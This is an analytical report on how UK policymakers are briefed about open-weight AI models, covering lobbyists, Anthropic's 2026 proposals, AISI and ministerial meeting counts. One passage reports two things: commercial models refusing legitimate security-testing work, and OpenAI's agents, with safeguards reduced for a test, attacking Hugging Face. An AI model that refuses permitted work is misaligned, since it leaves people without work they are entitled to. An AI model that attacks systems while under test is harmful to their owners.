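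The difference between Llama 2's licence and Falcon's matters a great deal to a start-up, which needs to know whether it can sell a product built on the model. It matters far less for security, because a criminal can fine-tune either model as easily and is unlikely to be put off by the licence. An MP who lumps the two together has made a mistake about competition policy, but the simplification is harmless when the concern is misuse.

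### Who briefs policymakers on open models

#### OpenUK, Meta and the start-up lobby

OpenUK, which disclosed that it had partnered with Meta on the release of Llama 2, wanted the government to consult open source organisations more. It told the committee that the risks of opening up models were "largely the same" as those of closed ones, because bad actors could generally get hold of new technology anyway. This was the weakest part of its evidence, because OpenUK ignored the control that closed developers keep over their models after release.

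However, OpenUK showed some independence from its partner by warning that blurring the meaning of "open source" suited companies whose licences might give them long-term control over everyone who built on their models. Llama 2's licence could raise that worry, although OpenUK noted that Meta's website did not call the model open source.

Meta also reaches government directly. It funded the fellowship that builds open source tools for public services, and lgonza's post lists three outside lobbying firms it used in Britain. Meta benefits if ministers treat open release as normal, because developers who build on its models strengthen its position against competitors with closed models.

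The Startup Coalition described itself as "the policy voice for start-ups and scale-ups" in evidence to a House of Commons committee on how small firms adopt AI. Start-ups have a clear interest in cheap models. Kamall disclosed his link with the coalition and asked ministers about open and closed models again in November 2024, but neither shows that the coalition suggested the question.

#### Yann LeCun at the all-party group

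Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, made a broader case for open models at the January 2026 meeting. CMS, a law firm on the all-party group's advisory board, lists no company affiliation for him, so the meeting is not evidence of lobbying by Meta.

LeCun expected AI systems to choose most of what people read and watch. He argued that all such systems would be biased, so societies would need many of them, just as they need many newspapers. He thought this variety required open-weight models, which anyone could fine-tune. Each country could collect data in its own languages and help train a shared model. He wanted governments to regulate the deployment of AI but not its research and development. Regulating research and development, he said, would "kill open source" and give the largest companies control of the rules.

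His argument is a good reason to have several capable open models but a weaker reason to publish every model, since a country could have a wide choice of news assistants without anyone publishing the model best at hacking.

At a meeting with four experts, an MP asked how parliamentarians could avoid being "hoodwinked" and protect the human race. LeCun compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about turbojets in 1915. None of the experts asked for a law to restrain AI technology. ControlAI was telling parliamentarians almost the opposite that winter. An MP with four staff and no technical training could hardly judge between the experts and ControlAI except by reputation.

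#### Anthropic's proposals

The dispute over open models intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. On 22 July, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models. Critics called this an attempt at regulatory capture. Two days later, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land (2026).

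Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed, so it had as clear a commercial interest in the outcome as the closed developers did.

Anthropic (2026) responded on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He thought open models could be riskier than closed ones because developers lose control of them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate businesses were unlikely to be the ones using them for crime.

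Amodei wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against companies that train models on a competitor's outputs on an industrial scale. He also wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's suggestion that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared, for example, that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to organise.

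Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from rules that held back free alternatives. It has tried to answer this objection by proposing to exempt small developers. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reported that the company wants rules to cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer had AI revenue of over $500 million or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could block a model covered by these rules if it posed catastrophic risks.

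These thresholds would protect a university or a ten-person company. They would also exempt a dangerous model that a medium-sized laboratory had trained cheaply, perhaps on the outputs of a larger model.

A test applied equally to open and closed models would probably still stop more open ones, because examiners should test open models without their safeguards. This would be fair if the purpose was to measure real danger, but supporters of open models have good reason to suspect that the same rule would restrict open models more.

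Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) was a British reply published three days after the post. The law firm accepted that publishing weights removes nearly every technical control, and it called a capability threshold with exemptions for small developers "the right structure". But it did not think AI companies should set the threshold alone. It found Anthropic's complaint about copied outputs hard to understand, given that the industry had faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It said Amodei's argument about China might be right as American policy but was not an argument about safety.

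Mishcon de Reya also drew a lesson from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for a test, while Hugging Face's defenders were using commercial models that restricted the skills they needed. The firm said security testers often had to run open models on their own machines because commercial ones refused legitimate work, and it suggested giving accountable professionals wider access. The firm has an interest in the matter because it uses both kinds of model in its practice.

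Anthropic's post was about American policy, and there is no sign that a British minister has adopted its proposals. It is still relevant to Jonathan Reynolds's fear that Britain would lose access to the best models if testing were compulsory, since one of the companies that supply them says it wants such tests. Anthropic might not want a separate British test with its own forms and delays.

#### Officials and academics

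Hogarth told peers that when he joined the science department in 2023, it had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had left a doctorate unfinished to advise the secretary of state. Eleven weeks later his taskforce had ten people with frontier expertise. AISI, which grew out of the taskforce, now has more than 100 technical specialists. That growth has probably improved the government's understanding of open models more than any briefing of MPs, because AISI can download a model and test it instead of relying on what a company says.

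AISI sells nothing, but it needs companies' goodwill to get early access to closed models, and it needs ministers' support for its budget. It has no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of open models, though it could have reasons to avoid recommending a law that companies or ministers disliked.

Academics have interests too, but these do not always predict their views. Lawrence had worked for Amazon, and he holds the DeepMind professorship at Cambridge. Yet he warned the Lords committee about regulatory capture and said that leaving large technology companies in charge would be "autocracy by the back door". He also objected to Hogarth's claim that government had lacked expertise, because he had been advising it for seven years. The Oxford researchers who briefed parliamentarians in July 2026 covered computing power. Academics have no single position on open weights for a minister to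 follow.

#### How much access each side gets

AI companies meet ministers far more often than their critics do. Using official disclosures, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and AI companies or their allies from October 2024 to December 2025, including 314 at the science department. Industry voices outnumbered others there by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, while all voices from outside industry had 28 combined. The campaign group ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across the whole government.

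Those figures cover AI in general, and "industry" includes both open and closed developers, so they do not show whether ministers heard more often from supporters or opponents of restricting open weights. MPs do not have to disclose their meetings, and the pattern there might be different.

Constituents mostly reach politicians by email. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 messages through its online tool by May 2026. The group also tells MPs what voters think. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025), from a YouGov survey, found that 71 per cent of the public supported a licensing regime for AI. Such a regime could cover publishing weights, but the headline results concern superintelligence and its regulation.

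### Whether contact changes minds

A meeting shows that somebody had a chance to persuade a politician. Showing that the politician's view changed requires evidence of what they thought beforehand, which is rare.

ControlAI's signatures come closest, since they usually followed a briefing and publicly committed people to an unpopular-sounding claim about extinction. Staff and MPs had warned the group that nobody would sign a statement containing that word. But a peer who was already worried about AI might have signed as soon as they were given a statement, whether or not the briefing persuaded them. Constituents' emails are estimated to have had much less effect, directly producing about five to ten supporters, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 messages.

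Viscount Camrose is unusual because his earlier view is on record. As AI minister in 2023, he said that nobody yet had the evidence to justify a law on frontier AI. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* now names him among supporters of binding regulation. He had already expected binding rules to come eventually, he has since left office, and AI has become far more capable. Any of these could explain his signature as well as a briefing could. His signature also doesn't show what he now thinks about publishing weights, which worried him as a minister.

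Campaigners have had a clearer effect on the wording of proposals. ControlAI drafted Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill, according to Pinsent Masons, and contributed to his clause on shutting down data centres. Sobel already supported the group, so this is evidence that it could give a willing MP legal text he would have struggled to write with his own staff. The government accepted neither proposal.

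AISI has the best documented influence on policymakers' understanding of open models, because Narayan's answer to an MP in December 2025 echoed its report. His officials may have drafted the answer, and he might have held the same view anyway, but the government did adopt AISI's explanation.

The influence of industry's hundreds of meetings with ministers is harder to judge. Many of the companies want light regulation, as ministers do, but they may not have persuaded ministers of it, because the preference for regulating uses of AI dates back to at least 2018, under a different party and long before those meetings. The companies may have made ministers more confident in a policy they already had, or helped to stop Labour from abandoning it, but a list of meetings can't show which explanation is right.

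A short quiz would reveal more about MPs' understanding than another survey of their confidence. YouGov could ask MPs whether a developer can withdraw published weights, whether users can remove a model's safeguards and whether an open-weight model always comes with its training data. It could also ask whether they would limit publication. By putting these questions to the same MPs before and after a demonstration by AISI, it could measure what they had learned and whether that had changed their minds.
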